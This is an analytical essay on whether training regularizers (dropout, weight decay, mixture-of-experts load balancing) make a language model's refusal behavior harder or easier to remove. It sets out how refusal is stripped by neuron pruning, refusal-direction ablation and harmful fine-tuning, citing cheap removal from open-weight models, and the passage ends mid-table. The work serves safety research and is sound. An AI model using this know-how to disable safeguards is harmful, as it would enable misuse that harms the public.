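# Do training regularizers that spread computation make refusal harder or easier to remove?

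## What refusal, redundancy and regularizers are

Refusal is a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add it late in training, and anyone with access to the model's internals can try to remove it. How hard that is may depend on which components produce it. If only a few do, disabling them ends refusal. But the model should keep refusing after losing some components if training has given it many that can each produce refusal alone.

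A regularizer is a penalty or a source of noise, added to training, that favors some solutions over others with equal training loss. Three common ones, dropout, weight decay and load balancing, can change how many parts of a network carry a learned behavior. They affect wanted and unwanted behavior alike, so redundancy that makes refusal harder to remove might also make dangerous knowledge, for example about virology, harder for a developer to delete. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) hypothesized that dropout leaves "multiple independent copies of facts" in a model and so makes the facts harder to edit. They inferred the copies from how well edits worked and did not look for the copies themselves.

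### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, doesn't deliberately teach the model to refuse anything. Developers teach refusal afterwards, in supervised fine-tuning, by mixing ordinary instructions and good answers with harmful requests paired with refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the written reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

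Developers also use preference optimization, which trains on a better and a worse reply to the same request, and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's own replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI combines the stages. Supervised examples first teach the model to reason over a written safety policy, and reinforcement learning then refines the behavior. The older version of this training rewarded correct refusals. The newer one, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A bare "I can't help with that" now scores low, while a safe partial answer can score high. Most removal experiments use open chat models that follow the older pattern of either complying fully or refusing, and it is unclear how far their results apply to models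 trained to give safe partial answers.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three different methods to train three base models to refuse, and found that the internal computation behind refusal differed with the method. A result about how one model stores refusal may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

### Why removal matters most when weights are public

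A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can put filters around it, watch for misuse and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company loses these controls when it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Users can switch off external filters on their own copies, alter the weights and pass the result on. The paper notes that OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update encouraged self-harm, but that it has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

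The only remaining safeguard is whatever safety is built into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues don't expect any safeguard to survive unlimited fine-tuning, so they set the lower goal of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Such fine-tuning can currently be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) includes an earlier result in which one team removed safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

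Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models require substantial hardware and expertise, which limits how many people can modify them. But they also point out that one modified copy can spread to many users. Refusal therefore has to be removed only once, so making removal modestly harder may protect less than it seems to.

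### Neurons, the residual stream and directions

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which works as a running sum. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as starting with a representation of the token alone. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer does this twice, once with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once with a block of neurons.

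A neuron takes a weighted combination of the numbers in the stream and produces one number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that activation. Later layers receive only the total, not the separate contributions of earlier neurons and attention blocks.

The stream holds thousands of numbers per token, so its state at any moment is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a pattern in that space, and one number measures how far the point lies along it. Many neurons can write along the same direction, and one neuron's pattern usually has components along several. A refusal direction is one that separates refused prompts from answered ones and that, when removed, makes the model refuse less. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 chat models. The refusal margin is how strongly the model's internal state favors refusing over complying.

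### Four kinds of removal

Neuron pruning switches off selected neurons by holding their activations at zero. This removes their contribution to the stream and leaves all other weights unchanged, although neurons in later layers may respond differently because their input has changed. The choice of neurons matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety behavior. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a training method designed to resist this attack, is motivated by the same concern that ordinary refusal training reinforces the neurons that already encode refusal, so the signal stays concentrated in them.

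Directional ablation removes the component of the model's activations that lies along a chosen direction. Every neuron can still contribute to the residual stream, except along that direction. Arditi and colleagues show that editing the weights can have exactly the same effect, so the removal can be permanent in a published copy of the model.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on examples of compliance with harmful requests. It adjusts many weights at once in whatever way makes compliant replies more probable, without targeting a particular part of the model. This may weaken the components that produce refusal, or leave them intact and strengthen something that outweighs them. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets also sometimes degrades refusal by accident.

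Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability or a body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology. Unlike with refusal, the developer is the one trying to remove it, and fails if it persists. Casper and colleagues describe knowledge as hard to remove once a model has learned it. A common check is relearning, in which brief further training restores the capability if the unlearning was shallow.

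The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. This rate can be well below 100% even without safety training, perhaps partly because a base model often fails to answer properly. On 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, some of them disguised, Nguyen and colleagues measured 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B before any safety training. The rate fell to 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, to 6.7% when the training examples included written reasoning, and to 1.2% after preference optimization, though the last model was trained on a somewhat different set of prompts.

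The choice of scoring method and system prompt can change the results more than the effect under study does. A damaged model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing without becoming dangerous, so Arditi and colleagues score refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" separately from harmful content. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Differences like these can make comparisons of attack success rates across papers misleading.

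### Three regularizers

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, each with probability *p*, and draws a new random set at every step. Because any activation might be missing, training favors networks that work without any single one. Dropout is off when people use the finished model. Of the three regularizers, it has the most obvious link to redundancy, but developers have mostly abandoned it in pretraining because it guards against overfitting, and a model that sees each text only once hardly overfits. Liu and colleagues trace the decline from *p* = 0.5 in 2012, to 0.1 in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, to no reported use in LLaMA.

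Dropout could return to pretraining, because developers are running short of new text and now repeat some of it. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that strong dropout lowers performance when repetition is low but greatly reduces the damage from extreme repetition. For now, so few large released models were pretrained with dropout that they offer little direct evidence about its effects.

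Weight decay shrinks the weights toward zero at each training step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists a coefficient of 0.1 for three recent open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At Kimi K2's peak learning rate of 0.0002, this shrinks a weight by 0.002% per step, which adds up over a long run unless gradient updates keep pushing the weight back. Weight decay is standard, but it doesn't always cover every weight. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, exempts biases and token embeddings.

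Weight decay might be expected to spread a behavior across weights because it was originally a penalty on their squares. One weight of 6 adds 36 to the penalty, while two weights of 3 doing the same job add 18. Apte cautions that with modern optimizers weight decay is no longer equivalent to such a penalty, and that its main benefits today are stable training and a lower final loss. So the arithmetic is suggestive at best for current models.

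Load balancing applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 per token. Without load balancing, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and some of the hardware idle. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes two usual remedies. One is a penalty that grows as the experts' shares of tokens become more unequal. The other adds a bias to each expert's routing score, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones.

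Current models often combine the two. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both describe router biases backed by a small balance penalty. These methods equalize the number of tokens each expert receives. Two experts with equal shares may still do entirely different jobs, so that neither can replace the other. Li adds that even load is not evidence of useful specialization. Only an experiment can show whether balanced load produces redundant refusal.

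### What counts as redundant

A set of components is functionally redundant for a behavior if each one contributes to it in the undamaged model, and the behavior persists when any one is removed because the others were already contributing enough to produce it.

Suppose a model gets a harmful prompt, and everything in the model except three neurons, A, B and C, adds up to 5 points toward complying. The model refuses if the three neurons together contribute more than 5 points toward refusing, and the excess is the refusal margin.

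| Arrangement | Contributions of A, B, C | Margin, undamaged | Margin without A | Margin without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 6, 6, 6 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Correlated only | 6, 0, 0 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Split | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Backup | 6, 0, 0 (B rises to 6 if A is off) | 1 | 1 | −5 |

In the redundant arrangement, any one of the three neurons is enough to produce a refusal. In the correlated arrangement, only A affects the reply, but B and C are also active on every harmful prompt, so a search for neurons whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts would find all three. Finding activity that correlates with refusal throughout a network is therefore weak evidence that refusal is hard to remove.

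The split arrangement is the easiest to mistake for redundancy because all three neurons contribute, but losing any one of them ends the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues call refusal in two of their Gemma-2-9B models "redundant" because the components they tested had broadly similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47 on their scale. Similar effects are as consistent with the split arrangement (2, 2, 2) as with the redundant one (6, 6, 6). Telling them apart requires removing components and checking whether the model still refuses.

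Even that test can't distinguish redundancy from backup components, which contribute nothing until others are damaged. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026), which presents another method of training against pruning, reports that after the original refusal neurons were removed from Qwen2.5-7B, a new search found different "compensatory" ones, and a second round of pruning led to yet another set. Those neurons may have been contributing all along or may have started only after the pruning, and telling which requires a measurement from before the first pruning. Dropout could plausibly encourage either redundancy or backups, since it trains the network under constant small damage.

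Low damage from a single removal is ambiguous in another way. Jha and colleagues measure how much a mixture-of-experts model's prediction error rises when they disable one expert. A small rise may mean that other experts compensate for the loss, or that the disabled expert contributed very little.

Spreading a behavior out also helps only if the margin is large enough. With contributions of 18, 0, 0, the margin is 13, the same as in the redundant arrangement, but removing A eliminates all of it. *No Single Neuron of Failure* gives the general version, that for a comparable total margin, pruning does less damage when more neurons share it. But contributions of 6, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2 both give a margin of 1, and both fail without A. A regularizer that spreads a thin margin across more neurons may just give an attacker more neurons to choose from.

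Redundancy that protects against one kind of removal may not protect against another. Suppose all three neurons in the 6, 6, 6 arrangement write along the same direction. The model still refuses if any two are pruned, but ablating that direction removes all 18 points. Fine-tuning could also leave all three neurons working and make the model comply by raising the pull toward complying from 5 points to 20.

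## What the mathematics predicts

An appendix to *No Single Neuron of Failure* derives a link between dropout and resistance to pruning in a few lines, as a local explanation of why the paper's training method works. Similar derivations for weight decay and load balancing give weaker predictions, and none of the three gives much reason to expect protection against directional ablation.

### Why dropout penalizes concentration

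Take one harmful prompt and write the refusal margin *r* as a sum:

*r* = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …

Each *c*ⱼ is one neuron's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by how much the margin changes per unit of that activation. *b* covers everything else in the model, such as attention. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, *b* was −5.

The usual version of dropout, called inverted dropout, divides the activations it keeps by 1 − *p* to make up for those it sets to zero. A neuron's contribution is therefore 0 with probability *p* and *c*ⱼ/(1 − *p*) the rest of the time. Its average is still *c*ⱼ, so the average margin doesn't change. But the contribution now varies from step to step, with variance *p*/(1 − *p*) × *c*ⱼ². Dropout treats each neuron independently, so the variances add up:

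variance of *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + *c*₃² + …)

The margin depends on the sum of the contributions, while the noise depends on the sum of their squares. Ten contributions of 1 give the same margin as one contribution of 10, but their squares add up to 10 instead of 100.

Noise in the margin raises the average training loss because the loss is convex, so losing two points of margin raises the loss more than gaining two points lowers it. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at least *μ* over the relevant range. Then a parabola with curvature *μ* that touches the loss curve at *r* never rises above it in that range. Because the noise has mean zero, the parabola's linear term averages out, and its squared term contributes *μ*/2 times the variance of the noise. Dropout therefore adds at least that much to the average loss, and training can reduce this increase by spreading the same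 margin over more neurons.

The table shows an example with a margin of 10, *b* = 0 and *p* = 0.15. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ʳ), a standard convex choice, and it equals 0.000045 in every row without dropout.

| Neurons | Contribution of each | Variance of margin | Average loss with dropout | Margin lost to pruning five | Upper bound on that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17.6 | 0.104 | 10 (only one to prune) | 22.4 |
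| 10 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.00014 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Going from one neuron to ten cuts the average loss by about 0.1. Going from ten to a hundred cuts it by less than 0.0001, because at a margin of 10 the loss curve is almost flat and moderate noise barely changes the loss. So dropout strongly favors spreading a refusal beyond a single neuron, but only weakly favors spreading it further once the margin is large. The effect continues for longer when the margin is small. At a margin of 2, going from ten neurons to a hundred still reduces the loss by about 0.003.

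### How much margin pruning can remove

If an attacker prunes *K* neurons, the margin falls by the sum of their contributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of *K* numbers is at most the square root of *K* times the sum of their squares. Therefore:

margin lost ≤ √(*K* × (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + *c*₃² + …))

Dropout penalizes this same sum of squares, which is the only link between dropout and pruning. Refusal survives the loss of any *K* neurons, even if an attacker picks the most important ones, as long as the original margin is larger than the bound.

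The bound is higher than the true loss in the examples above (7.1 against 5, and 2.2 against 0.5) because it must hold for even the least favorable arrangement with the same sum of squares. It is exact when the attacker prunes all ten equal neurons, since √(10 × 10) = 10.

The variance formula gives too high a value because it assumes a single random draw per neuron for the whole reply, whereas the actual training makes a new draw for every token. If a neuron contributes equally on 50 tokens, independent draws make the variance of its total contribution 50 times smaller than a single draw would. A network could then reduce the noise by having one neuron act on many tokens, without involving any other neurons.

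The assumption of local linearity is a more serious limitation. Each *c*ⱼ uses the slope of the margin in the undamaged model, and the derivation assumes that this slope stays the same as neurons are removed. *No Single Neuron of Failure* acknowledges that the result does not guarantee independent refusal routes.

The assumption can fail badly when neurons are functionally redundant. Suppose three neurons feed a later neuron whose output stops rising once its input is high enough, and any one of the three can push it that high. A small change to any of the three has no effect on the margin, so all three slopes are zero and every *c*ⱼ is zero. The bound then implies that pruning all three does not reduce the margin, when in fact it ends refusal. Backup neurons cause the opposite error, because the linear formula predicts a failure that they would prevent.

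The derivation is most reliable when each neuron contributes little and the attacker removes few neurons, and least reliable for heavy pruning.

### Dropout can turn neurons into copies

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their networks have one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so the output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices. With squared error, dropout adds a penalty scaled by *p*/(1 − *p*). Each hidden neuron contributes the squared length of its incoming weight vector times the squared length of its outgoing one.

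They proved that in the best solution this product is the same for every hidden neuron. Dropout favors neurons "with limited overall influence rather than a few important ones". When they trained such networks with 20 and 80 hidden neurons, the differences between neurons fell toward zero, and fell faster with stronger dropout.

But the second part of the same theorem implies that dropout also favors low rank. Any matrix is a sum of independent components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another with a certain strength. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, their sum is its nuclear norm, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. Mianjy and colleagues showed that for *n* hidden neurons, the dropout penalty at the best solution is *p*/(*n*(1 − *p*)) times the square of the nuclear norm of the two matrices' product. A penalty on the nuclear norm tends to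 eliminate weak components entirely, which lowers the rank.

Both effects appear in a network with two hidden neurons that has to learn a component of strength 10 and another of strength 1. Without dropout, each neuron could carry one component. With dropout at *p* = 0.5, the best solution omits the weak component, shrinks the strong one to 6.7 and splits it equally between the two neurons. Pruning one neuron then removes only half the output, while projecting out the direction the neurons share removes all of it.

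The pressure toward low rank weakens as the layer gets wider, because of the division by *n*. In this example, the weak component survives once there are ten hidden neurons. Language models have thousands of neurons per layer, so equal sharing may matter much more in them than the loss of components. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks, but leaves open what happens with nonlinear neurons and with classification loss functions.

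Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, studied nonlinear networks, still with squared error and with dropout only after the last hidden layer. There, too, dropout adds a penalty on the squared output of each neuron, summed over the training examples. This penalty is lower when neurons share the work on every prompt than when each neuron handles a different prompt. Suppose refusal needs a contribution of 6 on one harmful prompt and 2 on another. If one neuron handles the first prompt and a second neuron handles the other, the squares add up to 36 + 4 = 40. If both neurons respond to both prompts, contributing 3 and 1 each, the squares add up to 20.

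In their experiments, the neurons' incoming weights did gather along a few orientations, an effect called condensation. When a two-layer network was trained with dropout to imitate a single neuron, its neurons ended up with only two orientations, but they didn't cluster this way without dropout. Noise from very small training batches didn't cause condensation either, so the effect seems to be specific to dropout. It isn't universal, since a network trained on a single data point didn't condense.

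These were small networks that fitted curves and classified images, so applying the result to refusal is a guess. If it holds there, dropout would give a model many copies of the same detector for harmful requests. The copies would protect well against pruning but less well against a disguised prompt, because a prompt that gets past one copy will probably get past all of them.

### Weight decay has two effects

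The earlier argument that weight decay might spread a behavior applies to one weight at a time. Splitting a weight *w* into *n* parallel weights of *w*/*n* each cuts the penalty from *w*² to *w*²/*n*.

However, a neuron has weights for reading the residual stream and others for writing to it, and weight decay applies to both. Suppose a neuron reads with weight *s* and writes with weight *t*, so that it contributes *s* × *t* and adds a penalty of *s*² + *t*². The smallest penalty for a contribution of 6 is 12, with both weights set to √6. Three neurons that contribute 2 each have the smallest penalty when their weights are all √2, and that total is also 12. Spreading the contribution across neurons reduces the penalty only if something other than weight decay fixes the reading weights.

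In many current models, the arithmetic of weight decay even favors concentrating a contribution in one neuron. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 use gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from the input and then scale the result, so a neuron's contribution depends on the product of three weights. As long as the gate responds roughly linearly, one neuron with three weights of 2 can contribute 8, and its squared weights sum to 12. Eight neurons that contribute 1 each need three weights of 1 apiece, and their squared weights sum to 24. The simple *w*²/*n* argument is therefore a poor reason to expect weight decay to spread refusal over neurons.

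The effect of weight decay on directions is clearer, at least where two matrices multiply each other with nothing in between. Attention has two such pairs. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the value and projection matrices determine what attention writes into the residual stream. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, start from the known inequality that half the sum of the squared weights in two matrices is at least the nuclear norm of their product. They prove that the two quantities are equal at every local minimum, and that the gap closes exponentially fast under idealized gradient descent. A penalty on the squared weights therefore acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of the product.

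Suppose a target has five components with strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the penalty strength is 0.5. A single matrix keeps all five components and divides each strength by 1.5. A product of two matrices subtracts 0.5 from each strength and removes the two components that would fall below zero, leaving strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

The nuclear norm does not depend on how many ungated neurons carry a component. A hundred linear neurons that read along one direction and write along another can receive the same penalty as one neuron that does the same computation. Weak additional directions tend to vanish. So a behavior can be spread over many neurons even as weight decay concentrates it in few directions.

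It is unclear how much of this happens at ordinary settings. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter language model and found that the common weight decay coefficient of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank of both attention products compared with no decay. They measured rank as the share of singular values, counting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the total.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the check on OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. A weight decay coefficient of 0.1 left both products almost at full rank. A coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product, which matters more for refusal directions because it determines what attention writes.

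Even a clear fall in rank would be only indirect evidence about refusal, because rank counts the directions a matrix uses for everything it does. A full-rank matrix can still carry refusal along a single direction, and a matrix at half rank still has plenty of directions available for refusal. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to blocks of neurons, which have a nonlinearity between their two matrices.

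The choice of optimizer adds more doubt. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their result to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, only under simplifying assumptions, and Apte notes that frontier training is now shifting to another optimizer, Muon. Standard weight decay also evidently leaves a good deal of rank to remove. Researchers who want low rank have started to penalize the nuclear norm of each matrix directly, and *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) reports that models of 124 to 500 million parameters trained this way compress better than models trained with standard weight decay at the same validation loss.

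### Load balancing only counts tokens

Routers need balancing because their early preferences reinforce themselves. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed that favored experts train faster, which leads the router to choose them even more. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give the now common form of the balance penalty, for *n* experts:

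balance penalty = *n* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With 64 experts and one expert per token, spreading tokens evenly gives a penalty of 1, and sending them all to one expert gives 64. Training multiplies the penalty by a small coefficient and adds it to the ordinary loss. Because *f*ᵢ is computed from counts, it has no gradient, so the penalty works by lowering the router's probabilities for the busiest experts.

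The router-bias method avoids this extra term in the loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the bias only when the router picks experts, and weights each chosen expert's output by its original score. After each batch, every expert's bias moves up or down by the same small step. In the paper's 3-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's load was 4% above the average, compared with 52% under the penalty.

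Neither method depends on what the tokens are about. With 64 experts and one expert per token, an even share is 1/64 of the traffic, or about 1.56%. Suppose refusals make up 1% of all tokens. One expert can then process every refusal token, plus other tokens making up 0.56% of the traffic, while the other 63 experts share the rest equally. The load is perfectly even, but disabling that expert affects every refusal.

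Load balancing forces experts to share refusals only when refusals exceed one expert's quota. If refusals made up 5% of tokens, they would need at least four experts. Those experts could still divide refusals by topic, with one handling weapons and another fraud, for example, so that none could replace the others.

Using more experts per token doesn't change this much. In Kimi K2, which uses 8 of 384 experts for each token, the average expert processes about 2.1% of tokens. The same eight experts could handle every refusal if refusals made up less than that share of tokens. The balance formulas don't determine whether fewer than eight would be enough to produce a refusal.

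The amount of text over which a developer measures balance could matter more. Li lists several options, from a single sequence to the whole training batch. If each sequence must be balanced separately, a long refusal has to pass through many experts, whereas balancing only the batch can let a few experts specialize in refusing while unrelated text uses the others. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, was trained with balancing over the whole batch.

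If an attacker disables an expert, the router sends that expert's tokens to the next-highest-ranked experts, so refusal depends on whether those experts have learned to refuse. Teng and colleagues point out that balancing traffic across experts doesn't make lower-ranked experts competent on tokens they rarely see.

### Many neurons, one direction

Suppose the hundred neurons from the table all write along the same direction. Pruning five of them removes 5% of the margin, while projecting out the direction removes all of it. The sum of squares that governs dropout noise and the pruning bound would be the same if the neurons wrote along a hundred different directions, so it doesn't measure vulnerability to projection.

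Using more directions also gives limited protection. Suppose the neurons form ten groups, each writing along its own direction at right angles to the others. Projecting out one of these directions removes only 10% of the margin. But under local linearity, the assumption behind the pruning bound, the margin at any given layer depends on the residual stream only through a single weighted sum of its numbers. The weights define a direction that combines all ten, and projecting it out removes the contributions of all ten groups at once. Every prompt has such a direction, however widely the neurons spread their output.

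Spreading refusal over several directions can therefore make it harder to remove only if the combined direction varies between harmful prompts or later layers respond nonlinearly. If the direction varies, an attacker who removes one fixed direction stops some refusals and misses others. If later layers respond nonlinearly, they might, for instance, trigger refusal whenever any one of the ten signals is strong. Dropout and weight decay don't specifically encourage either arrangement, and the results on condensation and low rank suggest that, if anything, they push neurons toward shared directions.

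This arithmetic does not cover harmful fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change *b* and every *c*ⱼ together. The first evidence on directional ablation is mixed. The training method in *No Single Neuron of Failure* made refusal much harder to remove by pruning in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but it substantially reduced the success of directional ablation only in the Llama model.

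## Pretraining experiments with dropout and weight decay

The cleanest test of these predictions would be to pretrain the same model several times with different regularizers, teach each version to refuse, and then try to remove the refusal. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have varied dropout and weight decay in pretraining, but they measured how easily they could edit facts the models had learned or teach the models new tasks.

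### Editing facts in models pretrained with dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained BERT-base, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B at different dropout rates, with a single pass over the data. BERT learns to fill in missing words, while Pythia learns to predict the next token, as chat models do. The models trained without dropout did better at language modeling, grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. "Early dropout", which applies dropout only at the start of training, also did worse than no dropout.

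The editing test used only the BERT models and tried two methods, MEND and ReFT. An edit is meant to change one fact in a model without affecting anything else. MEND computes the gradient that would make the new answer more probable, and a small helper network turns that gradient into a change to the weights. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small adjustment to the model's internal representations. MEND was more successful on models pretrained without dropout, while ReFT showed no significant difference.

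Liu and colleagues suggest that the model stores several independent copies of each fact, which would explain both results. Suppose three copies each push 4 points toward the old answer. If MEND reverses one of them, the total still favors the old answer by 4 points, and the edit fails. ReFT can adjust the residual stream after all three copies have written to it, so it acts on all 12 points at once.

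But the copies are only a guess, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. If three copies all contribute to the answer, the gradient reaches all three, so a gradient-based method should be able to change them together. Copies would hinder it only if some were in layers it doesn't edit (MEND typically changes just a few), or if they were saturated, so that small changes to them had no effect. Dropout could also have left each fact in one place but with a larger margin. An edit that shifts the margin by 5 points would overturn a margin of 4 but not one of 8, regardless of the number of copies.

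The dropout models may simply have been worse overall. The ReFT result counts somewhat against this, since a generally worse model would probably be harder to edit by either method. Settling the question would require switching off the neurons that carry a fact and checking whether the model still produces it, in models trained with and without dropout, which Liu and colleagues didn't do.

BERT doesn't refuse anything, so the link to refusal is an analogy. MEND resembles harmful fine-tuning because both use gradients to change weights, and ReFT resembles directional ablation because both act on the residual stream. By this analogy, the results fit the mathematical prediction that dropout does little against directional ablation. They are also weak evidence that dropout might slow harmful fine-tuning, though MEND makes only one small, targeted change and an attacker can fine-tune for thousands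 of steps.

Dropout in pretraining comes before refusal training, so it can't spread refusal directly. It can only shape the components that refusal training builds on. If a base model has many overlapping detectors for violent or criminal topics, refusal training might connect refusal to all of them, or only to the few that reduce the loss fastest.

### What dropout bought in image networks

Experiments on image classifiers come closer to testing redundancy because they removed neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to train small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They then switched off more and more neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images.

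They expected dropout to protect a network only up to the fraction of neurons it removed during training. A network that memorizes its training data can survive dropout by copying each piece of information to a few other neurons, but dropout doesn't encourage more copies than that requires. If dropout removes each neuron with probability *p*, it removes all *k* copies at once with probability *p*ᵏ. To keep that risk at 1% or less, a network needs two copies at *p* = 0.1 and four at *p* = 0.3. Switching off a random half of the neurons would then destroy 25% of the information stored in two copies and about 6% of the information stored in four.

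To force some networks to memorize, Morcos and colleagues trained them on digits with shuffled labels. As expected, these networks lost little accuracy until the share of removed neurons reached the dropout rate used in training, but their accuracy fell soon after that. Networks trained on the correct labels held up much better past that point, and they were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. So when there was a real pattern to learn, tripling the dropout rate gave no visible extra protection. The experiment only compared these rates with one another, so it doesn't show how much the lowest rate helped compared with no dropout.

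Refusal is probably more like the correct labels, since a model that has learned to refuse also refuses harmful requests it never saw in training. Isolated facts, such as a person's date of birth, are more like shuffled labels because no general rule predicts them. Dropout might then produce extra copies of facts, as Liu and colleagues suppose, but do little for refusal. Dangerous knowledge would be harder to delete and refusal no better protected, which is the worst combination for a developer.

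Random removal is also a much weaker attack than the pruning that refusal has to withstand. If a feature is copied across four neurons, an attacker who can find them needs to switch off only those four. But the right neurons can be hard to find. Morcos and colleagues found that how selectively a neuron responded to one class of image hardly predicted how much damage its removal did. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit networks and −0.428 in a larger network trained on small color photographs, so in the larger network the more selective neurons tended to matter less.

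*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much accuracy fell on the image class most affected by removing a single unit. This measure is relevant because average accuracy can hide the loss of one ability, such as refusal. Applying 50% dropout to one layer greatly reduced the drop for every unit in that layer. It also lowered overall accuracy by 2% and left far fewer units with a meaning that a person could recognize. This is the best evidence that dropout reduces dependence on single neurons, but the experiment removed only one unit at a time and used a dropout rate far above the 10% once common in language models.

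### Self-repair appears without dropout

When researchers disable one component of a language model, later components often change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss, even when nobody has trained the model to withstand damage. This is called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts asking for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the score than it had in the intact model, and some blocks of neurons that had lowered the score now lowered it less.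 In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Earlier researchers had seen similar behavior in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused it. McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout as a necessary cause, because DeepMind had trained this model without any. They speculate that gradient descent might occasionally break components during training and so act as a "natural dropout". We can't tell from their result whether real dropout would have made self-repair stronger, since they had no matching model with dropout to compare.

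In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on ordinary text, and found self-repair. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's score minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better with the head disabled.

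Part of the repair happens because models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons, which varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

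Self-repair can come from a backup that takes over when a component is disabled, or from a component that was opposing the disabled one and stops once it is gone. The usual measurement doesn't distinguish the two, so self-repair alone doesn't show that refusal has backups. In the example below, component A promotes refusal, component B responds to A, and the rest of the model contributes 2 points toward complying.

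| B's role | A and B, intact | Margin, intact | A and B, A disabled | Margin, A disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
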